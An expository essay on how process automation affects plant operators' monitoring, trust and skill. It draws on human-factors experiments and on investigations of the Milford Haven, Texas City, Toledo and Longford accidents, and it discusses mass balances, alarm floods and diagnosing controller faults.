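Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to detect these events, but it is unclear who will notice a broken alarm. Making operators keep a written log does little to help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking the controller's decisions is harder still. A computer may process more measurements than a person can, and faster, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that check is of little use. Bainbridge concludes that a controller whose decisions people must check in detail must work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. The nine-rule kiln controller meets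 this condition, unlike a neural network.

Automatic control can also hide a failure, or "camouflage" it, as Bainbridge put it, by correcting its effects until it can correct no further. In an invented example, the reflux drum of a distillation column leaks slowly. The drum holds 1,000 kg of liquid, 60 kg of product leaves it every minute, and a low-level alarm sounds at 800 kg. For each kilogram missing, the level controller cuts the product flow by 0.1 kg/min at once, and by a further 0.005 kg/min every minute until the shortage is gone.

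A flange starts to leak, and the leak grows by 0.3 kg/min every hour, which is 0.005 kg/min every minute. A shortage of just 1 kg makes the loop cut the product flow at exactly the same rate. After a short adjustment the drum therefore stays at 999 kg while the product valve slowly closes:

| Hours since the leak began | Leak (kg/min) | Product flow (kg/min) | Liquid in the drum (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
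| 4.7 | 1.4 | 58.6 | 999 |
| 24 | 7.2 | 52.8 | 999 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 999 |
| 200 | 60 | 0 | 999 |
| 204.7 | 61.4 | 0 | 800 (alarm) |

If the valve had stayed where it was, the drum would have lost 200 kg in 4.7 hours, and the alarm would have sounded when the leak reached 1.4 kg/min. With the loop working perfectly, the alarm sounds after more than eight days, when the leak is over 40 times as large.

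In a real plant, somebody would probably notice the missing product before then. On the first day, though, a fall from 60 to 53 kg/min could easily be mistaken for a change in the feed. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system monitor for unusual movements. Here, an alarm set to sound when the flow of liquid into the drum and the flow out through the pipes differ by 5 kg/min would go off after about 17 hours. A controller that moves several valves at once could make a leak harder to spot by spreading the correction so that no single valve moves far.

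This masking follows from the arithmetic of feedback, but experiments are needed to find out how well people detect faults when they have only been watching.

### People who had steered and people who had watched

In the late 1970s Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, compared people who controlled a system with people who watched it. A cursor on a screen had to follow a moving target. Some participants steered it with a joystick, and others watched an autopilot steer it. About five times in each 150-second trial, the computer changed how the cursor responded, making it harder to keep stable, and participants pulled a trigger when they noticed.

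Eighteen male students were split into three groups for six days. One group steered for three days and then watched for three, another watched and then steered, and the last watched throughout. Those who steered noticed the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. Those who steered first were also better at watching afterwards than people new to the task, while those who had only watched showed no such gain. Watching first gave at most a small advantage in steering, which disappeared by the second day.

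This result fits Bainbridge's worry about the generation of operators who would come after those with manual experience, but each group had only six people and the task was very different from plant control. Kessel and Wickens's participants saw the cursor respond almost at once and got some of their feedback through the hand. An operator who changes a column's temperature setpoint gets no feedback through the hand and has to wait a quarter of an hour to see the effect.

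Experiments with pilots have suggested the opposite. In *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron (2019) reviews the research on detecting failures and calls it sparse and contradictory. In a study by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with some or all of the steering automated. They missed failures only in the direction they were steering by hand.

Rouse suggested an explanation in 1981: controlling by hand helps if it gives clues to the failure and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise it just adds work. This is plausible in a plant, where an operator busy with five loops may miss what an operator with one would catch. But it does not fully explain another experiment Gawron describes, in which people steered and managed fuel by hand while looking after an engine. They detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they also ran the engine task by hand,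 and fewer than 40 percent when it was automated, even though automation left them with less to do.

### Trust and self-confidence

Operators often decide for themselves when to use a controller, as they did at the cement kilns. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual. Lee studied this choice in four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant, reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), a dissertation supervised by Neville Moray. Participants could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

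A fault lowered trust over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred. Trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how people divided the work. A statistical model that followed both over time and allowed for each person's habitual preference accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Part of that figure must reflect the habitual preferences, which Lee linked to general attitudes to automation. Participants also checked a controller more often when they distrusted it.

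Lee's result suggests how skill loss could reinforce itself. Operators who practise less may become less confident in their manual control, leave the controller on for longer, and so practise even less. The experiments were too short to test this.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that people's trust in the automation of a simulated pasteuriser depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates and did not confirm another of its findings, that trust begins as faith. If trust depends mainly on perceived competence, operators will trust a control loop that holds a perfect level for eight days while masking a leak.

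### A good diagnosis aid that is wrong once

Some automatic systems tell the operator what has gone wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested such aids on 56 engineering students, who supervised a simulated space-capsule life-support system that could develop nine different faults in its oxygen and nitrogen supplies. After a day of training, one group of 14 worked without an aid, and three groups of 14 had aids that did different amounts of the work. The researchers told the aided students that the diagnoses were highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each one.

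Everyone worked by hand for 40 minutes. The aids then ran for two hours, and everyone finished with another 40 minutes by hand. With an aid, correct diagnoses rose from between 81 and 86 percent to almost 100 percent, against 91 percent for the students without one. Near the end of the two hours, the aids gave a single wrong diagnosis:

| What the aid did | Time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
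|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out once the student agreed | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed this fault correctly. The differences among the three aids in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.

Students with an aid were nearly always correct when it was right and correct 57 percent of the time when it was wrong, assuming that everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis found the right one. At those rates, they would do better overall than the unaided group, which was correct 91 percent of the time, if the aid were right more than about four times in five. This calculation treats all faults as equally serious, but an aid is most likely to be wrong about an unusual fault, which may also be the most dangerous.

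Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on those readings than they had when checking earlier, correct diagnoses, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many of them looked at the readings without taking them in. For any controller that runs in advisory mode, a log of operators opening the right displays and accepting each recommendation is therefore not proof that they checked it.

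In a second experiment, with 88 students, the aid gave only some of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. A failure of the aid affected trust and checking more than a run of correct diagnoses did. Training that includes a few wrong diagnoses might therefore help more than a warning.

Making the user do part of the diagnosis may also help. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students used one of two aids that gave the same advice. One required them to enter readings from the affected systems, and the other diagnosed the fault automatically. Students took more wrong actions with the automatic aid and were less systematic when they later had to work without it.

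Manzey and colleagues found less loss of skill than Bainbridge's argument would predict. When the students worked without the aids for the last 40 minutes, they diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster, so their knowledge had not suffered. Manual skill declined only among students whose aid had carried out the repairs, who became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range while the others improved. However, two hours is hardly long enough to lose much skill or knowledge.

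The same experiment shows that automation can free attention. The students had to write down a carbon dioxide reading every minute, and those with the most automatic aid became better at remembering to do so as soon as the aid was switched on. Bainbridge had already cited similar evidence from a study by Johannsen and Rouse. With an autopilot, pilots planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them time to think.

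### Professional crews

Most of these participants were students who had known the system for a few days. Wickens, Manzey and others pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine work but made performance worse when the automation failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the 18 experiments tested professionals in realistic conditions.

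In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the effect in nuclear control rooms by re-examining four simulator studies linked to the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In one, automation took a simulated reactor from cold start-up to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. A search of the data found 17 cases in which a crew had probably lost track of events. After experts reviewed these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

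In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea with licensed crews by varying how much of their written procedures a computer automated. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same journal issue with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that the procedure computer never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and an aid that works properly might well help a crew deal with that. They also object that the awareness test had operators identify the important measurements rather than give their current values, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved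 as automation increased.

The objection about the valve is strong, and it limits how far the reply applies. Plants often have faults while the controller still works, and for those cases the nuclear crews are better evidence than students with a faulty aid. When the aid itself is wrong, experience does not fully protect operators. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots given wrong advice about icing did worse than pilots given none, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice.

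### What nobody has measured in a working plant

Bainbridge's claim about monitoring has the best support. People who rely on a good automatic system, including professionals, often miss its errors. The claim that manual skill fades has weaker support, from small effects over short periods. The experiments provide almost no evidence about how knowledge of a process fades over years, which matters most for a plant where the controller rarely needs help.

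Studies of skill retention test people after longer gaps. Participants typically learn a procedure, such as starting up a simulated plant, go a week or more without it, and then try to repeat it, some of them after a refresher. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, added stress to such a test, which brings it closer to a real emergency. But a continuous plant can run for a year or more between start-ups, far longer than the gaps in these experiments.

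Chemical companies have begun to act without waiting for better evidence. In *Exploiting Operator Training Systems in chemical plants*, Cuypers, Boelen and Logist (2025) write from BASF's site in Antwerp that automation and demographic change are reducing operators' experience and skill. They describe training simulators as the company's response. This is a company's judgement of its own plants, and it does not separate the effect of automation from the effect of experienced staff leaving.

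*What should I do now?*, a pair of field studies in the chemical industry, found that 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergencies after refresher training in virtual reality. It also notes that the industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. Because the participants were still learning the job, the studies cannot show how ten years of watching affects an operator who was once good at it.

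Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that seemed unrealistic, giving them simulator practice. A company about to install a learned controller could check whether either is enough by testing operators' manual control on a simulator before installation and every year afterwards.

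## Accidents in which operators misread an automated plant, 1994 to 2022

Unlike experiments, which last a few hours and injure nobody, accident investigations show what professional crews do when they misread a real plant. They leave out the shifts on which somebody noticed the problem in time. Official reports cover three such accidents at refineries: Milford Haven in Wales, Texas City in Texas and Toledo in Ohio. In all three, the operators had alarms, displays and automatic control loops, yet liquid filled equipment that was not meant to hold it. None of the accidents involved a learned controller.

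### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven, and lightning started a fire that shut down its crude distillation unit. By the end of the morning, the only unit still running in the neighbouring cracking complex was the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. The cracker exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

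HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the regulator's investigation, traces the explosion to a vessel whose faulty outlet valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending in flammable liquid until the vessel was full, and the liquid then escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off waste gas. A drum on the flare line, which separates out small amounts of liquid, could not handle this much, and its outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour came out, ignited 110 metres away and exploded. The fires burned until Tuesday evening, because the flare no longer worked and letting the fuel burn was the safest way to get rid of it.

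A screen can show a shut valve as open if, for example, it displays the signal sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. Operators can check this by comparing the vessels on either side of the valve. If liquid is leaving one, the other should be receiving it.

The screens at Milford Haven made that check difficult. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official report on Texas City, notes that the instruments for the tower's level and outflow at Milford Haven were also wrong. Each screen covered one part of the unit in detail, and none gave an overview. The control system did not calculate a mass balance, which compares the material entering a piece of equipment with the material leaving it, and the operators did not know how to calculate one.

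The operators also had very little time to think. According to HSE's full report of 1997, there were 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

HSE criticises the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A shutdown would have stopped the flow into the tower even if nobody had found the faulty valve. Operators who cannot explain what a plant is doing can still make it safe by shutting it down, if they accept the lost production.

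### Texas City, 2005

At BP's Texas City refinery, a distillation tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall separated a petrol ingredient called raffinate into a light and a heavy product. On 23 March 2005 the crew restarted it after a month of maintenance. A level transmitter measured the height of the liquid in the bottom of the tower, but only between 4 and 9 feet. Under the written procedure, the crew should have filled the tower to 50 percent of that range, or 6.5 feet. The night crew stopped filling it when the screen showed 99 percent, but the liquid had actually reached 13 feet.

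The day crew resumed at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve at the bottom shut. The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, believed he had been told not to send the heavy product to storage. His colleagues outside believed that the instruction concerned the light product. For the next three hours liquid went in and almost none came out:

| Time | Reading on the screen | Height this represents (ft) | Actual height of liquid (ft) | Density that explains the reading (water = 1) |
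|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 | 67 | 0.66 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 | 98 | 0.62 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 | 140 | 0.56 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 | 158 | 0.55 |

Investigators calculated the actual heights afterwards. The last column follows from how the transmitter worked.

### Why the reading fell as the tower filled

The transmitter contained a displacer, a solid body hanging in a chamber connected to the tower. Liquid pushes up on the displacer with a force equal to the weight of the liquid displaced. As the level rises along the displacer, it submerges more of the body and the force increases, so the transmitter can convert the force into a level reading.

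Once the displacer is fully submerged, the buoyant force on it no longer rises with the liquid level and depends only on the liquid's density. The instrument then measures density, but the screen still labels the reading as level.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board tested the transmitter after the accident. Fully submerged, it read 100 percent in a liquid with a density of 0.705 times that of water. In a lighter liquid the reading falls in proportion:

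reading = 100% × density ÷ 0.705

Cold raffinate has a density of about 0.67, which gives a reading of 95 percent. At 300 °F (149 °C), the temperature at the bottom of the tower when it overflowed, the density is about 0.55, which gives a reading of 78 percent. The furnace heated the liquid all morning, so the reading drifted down from 97 to 78 percent while the tower filled.

The data sheet that technicians should have used to calibrate the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid. A transmitter correctly set for hot raffinate would have stayed at the top of its scale all morning. That would have warned operators better than a falling reading, but they still could not have told from it whether the tower held 10 feet of liquid or 158.

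A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tower could have shown that the level on the screen was wrong, but the tower had none. A 158-foot column of raffinate exerts roughly 40 pounds per square inch at its base, while the 7.9 feet shown on the screen would exert about 2.

### What a mass balance would have shown

The operators could also have worked out the level from the flow meters. Feed was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour. The tower holds 154,800 gallons over its 170 feet, about 911 gallons a foot, so with the outlet shut the level should have risen 38 feet an hour. If the feed ran at that rate from the restart, it added 54 feet by 11:16. With the 13 feet already there, that makes 67 feet, the height the investigators calculated.

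The board operator did not know about the 13 feet, and one of his flow meters wrongly showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving through the shut valve. Even with this false outflow subtracted, the flow readings showed the tower gaining 15,900 barrels a day, enough to raise the level by 30 feet an hour. A calculation from these readings would have predicted a rise of almost 10 feet by 10:10, less than 20 minutes after the restart. The transmitter had a range of 5 feet, and its reading was not rising.

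At first the falling level could have had an innocent explanation, because some of the liquid goes into pipes and heat exchangers during a start-up, and operators expected the level to drop when they started the pumps. The night crew had already filled this equipment, but the log entry was so brief that the board operator thought they had filled only the tower. After an hour, though, nearly 28,000 gallons would have been missing, far too much to overlook.

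The control system had both flow readings but showed them on separate screens. Neither the start-up procedure nor the operators' training explained how to calculate a balance. A display could have calculated the balance continuously and raised an alarm when the resulting level differed from the transmitter's reading. This would have needed no new instruments and would have worked despite the false outflow reading.

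### The last forty minutes

The operators noticed signs of trouble, but they had a familiar explanation for each. At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower reached 33 pounds per square inch because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen trapped above it. The crew blamed the pressure on excess heat at the bottom of the tower, which had occurred in earlier start-ups. They opened a vent and reduced the fuel to the furnace, and the pressure fell.

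The pressure rise also made the board operator worry that no heavy product was leaving the tower. He began to open the outlet valve at 12:42, liquid started to flow out at 12:59, and by 13:02 the outflow matched the feed. This was the right correction, but it came too late and at first made matters worse, because the hot outflow passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The tower's contents heated quickly, expanded and began to boil, so the level kept rising even though the amount of liquid had begun to fall.

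At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the vapour pipe at the top of the tower. This pipe ran 148 feet down the side to three relief valves, and the weight of the liquid forced them open. The operators saw the pressure jump to 63 pounds per square inch and suspected trapped gas or a lack of reflux. They started the reflux pump and cut the furnace fuel, but did not stop the feed.

In six minutes the valves released 51,900 gallons of fuel into a drum whose vent stack was open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm failed, and fuel shot out of the stack. The engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour at 1:20 p.m. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby office trailers and injured 180 people.

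The board operator had trusted the level reading partly because it fell as the tower warmed up, as the level normally did. A separate high-level alarm should have gone off at 7.9 feet, but worn parts had jammed it, and he took its silence as confirmation that the reading was right.

### What a controller could have learned from earlier start-ups

The crew's decision to fill the tower so high was not unusual. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined computer records of 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the one that ended in the explosion. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. In at least 14 of the 18 earlier start-ups, the level had therefore risen too high for anyone to read.

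The liquid level in the tower swung widely during start-ups, and if it fell too far, the furnace would lose its flow of liquid. Operators knew this could damage the furnace tubes or shut the furnace down and delay the start-up, so they kept the level high and often controlled the outlet valve by hand. BP had not trained them on the danger of overfilling. Across the 19 start-ups, the tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm and about five hours below its low-level alarm.

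Nobody trained a controller on these records, so any account of how one would have behaved is inference. A controller that imitated the operators would probably have filled the tower past the top of the scale and kept the outlet shut for part of the start-up, as they did. None of the earlier start-ups had ended in an explosion, so nothing in the data would have marked these actions as mistakes.

A controller that optimised over a fitted model could have failed differently. The stored "level" was the transmitter's output, which fell when an overfull tower warmed up. A model trained to predict that output could have learned that heating lowers the level. Its predictions on 23 March might have been very accurate, because the displayed level did fall. If the controller's designers had also penalised furnace shutdowns, training would have favoured a high level even more strongly.

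Comparing the start-up with past ones might not have helped either. The crew heated the tower by 73 °F an hour, faster than the 50 °F in the procedure but slower than the 100 °F or more in most earlier start-ups. Software that looked for unusual heating rates would have rated this one as slower than usual.

The records contained warnings. An engineer could have used the stored flows to estimate how much liquid the tower actually held. Pressure had exceeded its alarm limit in 14 of the 19 start-ups, and it had probably opened the relief valves in two start-ups since the beginning of 2003. But someone would have had to label these start-ups as failures before training a controller on them, and BP's managers had not treated any of the earlier 18 as abnormal.

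### Toledo, 2022, and alarm floods

The third accident happened at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo on 20 September 2022. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes how a disturbance spread through the refinery. The disturbance included a leak in the equipment that preheats feed for a unit processing naphtha, a light, petrol-like liquid. The main crude-oil tower became unstable, and the liquid level in the drum that collects liquid from its top was too high. Naphtha then overflowed from an absorber tower in the gas plant into the fuel gas mix drum, which blends gas for the refinery's furnaces.

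Liquid in a fuel gas system is dangerous because it can reach the burners. In December 2005, it made flames shoot out of two furnaces at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. The crew at Toledo therefore had an obvious reason to get the naphtha out of the drum. Workers drained it to the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud and caught fire, killing two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey.

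The Toledo control system raised 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 52 every ten minutes, with a peak of 281. Engineers commonly define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Even if four operators had shared the alarms equally, each would have received an average of 13 every ten minutes, which is above that threshold.

Alarm floods happen because engineers choose each alarm's limit separately, usually with one fault in mind. If a distillation column's condenser fails, the pressure and the top temperature rise, the reflux drum runs low, and the flows of reflux and product drop. This one fault sets off five alarms, and the units that receive the product soon add their own. A measurement that hovers around its limit can also set off the same alarm again and again.

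An operator who needed one minute to read each alarm, work out its cause and act on it could have dealt with ten alarms in Toledo's worst ten minutes, leaving 271. The natural response is to silence alarms without reading them, which means missing any important ones. Sorting alarms by priority helps only if few of them have a high priority.

After the Milford Haven accident, IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, recommended that plants limit their alarms to a number that the board operator can effectively monitor, and document the response that each one requires. Documenting the responses helps to limit the number, because an alarm that requires no response can be removed. Software can also suppress alarms that predictably follow from a known event, such as low flow after a pump stops, but this may hide a second fault that produces the same alarm.

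Reducing the number of alarms would not have helped at Texas City. One high-level alarm started at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for ten hours, until the explosion. Operators routinely filled the tower past that alarm's limit, so they learned nothing new from it. The alarm that would have alerted them to an unusual level was broken. The explosion itself set off the hundreds of alarms that appeared on the screens at 1:20 p.m.

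### How the causes compare

False instrument readings were central to the accidents at Milford Haven and Texas City. The Chemical Safety Board lists four main safety issues for Toledo: overflow prevention, the management of abnormal situations, the alarm flood and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. So more reliable sensors alone would probably not have solved Toledo's problems.

People at Texas City knew the instruments were unreliable, but this did not affect the start-up. Operations staff had reported that the level transmitter needed repair, but supervisors decided there was no time to fix it during the shutdown. The second high-level alarm had failed several times in two years, and the maintenance system showed jobs on it as closed although nobody had completed the repair. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years. The day before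 the accident, a supervisor stopped technicians from testing the remaining alarms because the unit was about to start, then signed the form saying the tests were done. Experienced operators learn which readings to distrust, but that skill is of limited use when every other way to check a reading is also broken.

Poor displays at Milford Haven and Texas City split up the information that operators needed to compare. HSE had recommended mass balances and overview screens in 1997. At Texas City eight years later, the operator still had to combine numbers from two screens in his head.

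He also had little attention to spare, because he was responsible for three units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal operation. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had called for a second board operator during start-ups, but he worked alone. The supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and no one with experience of it replaced him. Two experienced technicians were helping elsewhere in the refinery. BP had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight, and the unit's operators had no simulator to practise on. A plant can also lack expertise because the company has moved it elsewhere, as happened before the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia.

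Fatigue probably played a part as well. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and slept five or six hours a night. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimates that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep, and suggests that fatigue kept the crew focused on the pressure instead of its cause. How much difference this made is unclear, because a rested crew would have seen the same false reading. Fatigue better explains why nobody questioned that reading for three hours than why the crew filled the tower so high, which was normal practice.

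Similar incidents had preceded both BP accidents. In February 1994 another tower in the same Texas City unit had overfilled while its level reading stuck at 91 percent. The crew spent 24 hours trying to lower the level without finding the blockage that was holding the liquid in. HSE sent its findings on Milford Haven to British refiners, including BP. Nine months after the Texas City explosion, BP overfilled the tower at Whiting because a newly installed level transmitter had failed and the outlet valve was shut. The report on Toledo has a chapter on what the refinery could have learned from Texas City and another on warning signs from a 2019 incident at Toledo.

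### Would more automation have prevented the accidents?

In *Texas City Refinery explosion*, Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020) name process automation as one safeguard against human error. The accident gives this view some support, because an ordinary control loop would probably have prevented the disaster using the same false reading that misled the operator. The procedure required the outlet valve to be in automatic mode, with a setpoint of 50 percent. The transmitter was wrong, but its reading was far above 50 percent all morning, so the loop would have kept opening the valve. Once open, the valve let out 27,500 barrels a day, more than the feed brought in.

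However, operators often kept that valve in manual because the level swung so much during start-ups, and a crew that believed the storage tank was full might have closed the valve in either mode. To make automatic control work, BP would have had to fix the swings and give clear instructions about the tanks.

The tower had no automatic feed shut-off, a safeguard that HSE had recommended after Milford Haven and that would have depended less on the crew. The shut-off would have needed its own sensor. If it had used the existing transmitter and cut the feed above 90 percent, operators might have bypassed it at first, because they usually filled the tower higher than that. By 11:50 a.m. the reading had fallen to 88 percent, so they could have switched the protection back on and the feed would have continued, with 98 feet of liquid in the tower. A shut-off triggered by a working float switch above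 the normal range would have stopped the feed whatever the transmitter read.

The opposing view is that more automation would have delayed recognition. It follows from Bainbridge's argument that a controller can hide a fault by correcting its effects. At Texas City, the rise in pressure at 12:41 p.m. made the board operator think about the missing outflow. A controller that held the pressure steady by adjusting the vent and the furnace might have removed that clue. The operator would then have had even less reason to open the valve, and the first sign of trouble might have been the relief valves opening.

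This is a serious objection to a controller that takes over the operators' adjustments and relies on the same instruments. It explains these accidents less well, because the operator at Texas City went almost three hours without recognising the problem even though no controller was masking it, and a controller could not have delayed recognition much further. Software that calculated a mass balance would have led the operator to recognise the problem hours earlier.

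Whether more automation helps depends on what engineers automate. There is good evidence for shut-offs with their own sensors and for automatic checks of one instrument against another. Simply adding alarms, which are also a form of automation, can make things worse, as Toledo shows. A more capable controller would also have been misled if it had used the level reading at Texas City or the valve signal at Milford Haven without checking it.

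## Diagnosis moves from site staff to vendors and remote centres, 1990s to 2026

At Texas City, a false level reading misled operators who were running the tower largely by hand. When a controller makes the adjustments, a false reading is only one possible cause of odd behaviour, and finding the actual cause may take several specialists. Since the 1990s, some companies have moved these specialists from their plants to head offices or central support groups, and others have come to depend on the controller's supplier.

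### Five faults that can look alike

Suppose the top of a distillation column should be at 60 °C, but the screen has shown 62 °C for two hours. An MPC controller sets the reflux, and more reflux should cool the top.

The temperature sensor may be stuck at 62 °C. The controller would then keep adding reflux, and the column might really be far too cold. The reflux valve may have stuck, so the controller calls for more reflux but none arrives. The process itself may have changed. If the feed contains more of the heavy component, or damaged trays separate it less well, the old amount of reflux is no longer enough. The controller's model may be wrong. If it overestimates the cooling effect of reflux by a factor of five, every correction will be far too small. The controller may also have the wrong goal or limit, such as a cap on reflux that somebody set during a pump repair and forgot to remove.

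| Fault | What tells it apart | What the check needs | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor | Neighbouring trays cool as reflux rises, but this reading stays still | Nearby readings, then a test instrument at the column | Operator, then instrument technician |
| Stuck valve | The signal to the valve rises, but the reflux flow does not | Signal and flow on one graph, then a look at the valve | Field operator, instrument technician |
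| Changed process | Sensor and valve both work, but the column responds differently from last month | Heat and material balances, feed analysis, maintenance history | Process engineer |
| Wrong model | The response differs from the prediction, although the plant has not changed | Stored predictions, the model itself, often a new plant test | Control engineer or supplier |
| Wrong goal or limit | Reflux sits exactly at its limit, or the controller is favouring another target | The controller's settings and the reasons for them | Operator, control engineer |

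The last column largely follows *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2008), written by two employees of Matrikon, which sold software for monitoring controllers. In the article's scheme, technicians get involved only after someone else reports a problem, so a valve can stay stuck while engineers study the model.

Someone has to go to the column to confirm a bad sensor or a stuck valve, but an engineer with the data can study the model from anywhere. A limit is easy to see on the screen, though perhaps only the shift that set it knows whether it still protects something.

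A changed process and a wrong model are especially hard to tell apart, because a change in the plant makes a good model wrong. The remedies can differ, however. If a heat exchanger is dirty, a new model will help the controller work despite the dirt, but cleaning the exchanger might be better. *Project Aims to Bolster Model-Based Control*, by de Leeuw, describes a partial test developed by Autoprofit, a European research project. Software makes small changes to the running plant, fits a new model to the response, and runs that model with the original controller in parallel. The comparison shows whether the plant has changed, which calls for a new model, or only the disturbances acting on it have changed, which calls for retuning.

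Sometimes a controller that seems faulty is working correctly. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, gives an example from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the moisture at two points. When one steam pressure reaches its limit, the moisture it controls can't return to target. The MPC then lets the other moisture drift off target too, because this brings the first one closer to its target. An operator used to separate loops may think that the controller has overreacted and switch it off.

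This example has two inputs and two outputs. The Matrikon article shows a controller for a crude-oil column with 40 variables to adjust and 94 to control, which makes 3,760 possible pairs. Not every pair has a model, but an engineer who suspects that one of the models is wrong still has many to check.

### Longford, 1998

Esso's gas plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, had been without resident engineers for six years when it exploded on 25 September 1998. The oldest of its three units used oil to absorb heavier hydrocarbons from natural gas. Hot oil also heated several vessels, including a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100 °C.

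The oil pumps stopped at about 8:20 a.m., and the operators could not restart them for hours. Cold liquid kept flowing through the exchanger, which reached about −48 °C within about an hour, cold enough to make its steel brittle. Shortly after noon the crew restarted a pump, and hot oil entered the cold exchanger, which cracked at about 12:26 p.m. The explosion and fire killed two men, injured eight and cut off Victoria's gas supply for about two weeks.

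The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* quotes at length from the Royal Commission that investigated the accident. The plant had faults of the kinds in the table on the morning of the accident. One temperature control valve had been malfunctioning for at least ten days, and apparently not everyone on the unit knew. In the Commission's preferred explanation for why the pumps stopped, another valve probably stayed partly open while its signal was at 0 percent.

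Engineers worked at the plant every day until 1991. In 1992 Esso moved them to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away, and they kept in contact with the plant through a data link, visits and telephone calls. The link carried only what the unit's computer system recorded, which covered about 30 percent of the unit's instruments. Much of the rest was recorded on paper charts that nobody kept. The Melbourne engineers typically worked on projects and did not monitor the process remotely.

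Telephoning managers off site did not help on the day either. Peter Wilson, the most senior person on site and one of the two men who died, rang the plant manager, who was away, to report a leak. The manager told him to ring the production manager in Melbourne, who was also out, so Wilson left a message.

The production manager later testified that moving the engineers was irrelevant, because they could see current and past data from Melbourne and the plant manager was an engineer. The Royal Commission disagreed, finding that the move "appears to have had a lasting impact on operational practices", that telephone calls and visits did not replace informal daily contact, and that Esso had not assessed the risks beforehand.

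However, the Commission put most weight on Esso's failure to train its staff in the danger of losing the hot oil and on the lack of a procedure for it, rather than on the engineers' move. It also found that Esso's failure to carry out a systematic hazard study of the unit had contributed. *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire* (Clarke, 2000) mentions the move as background but omits it from its list of the Commission's contributing factors. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, quotes the Commission as saying that cost-saving policies, possibly including the move, may have contributed, but that it could not establish "any more direct causal link".

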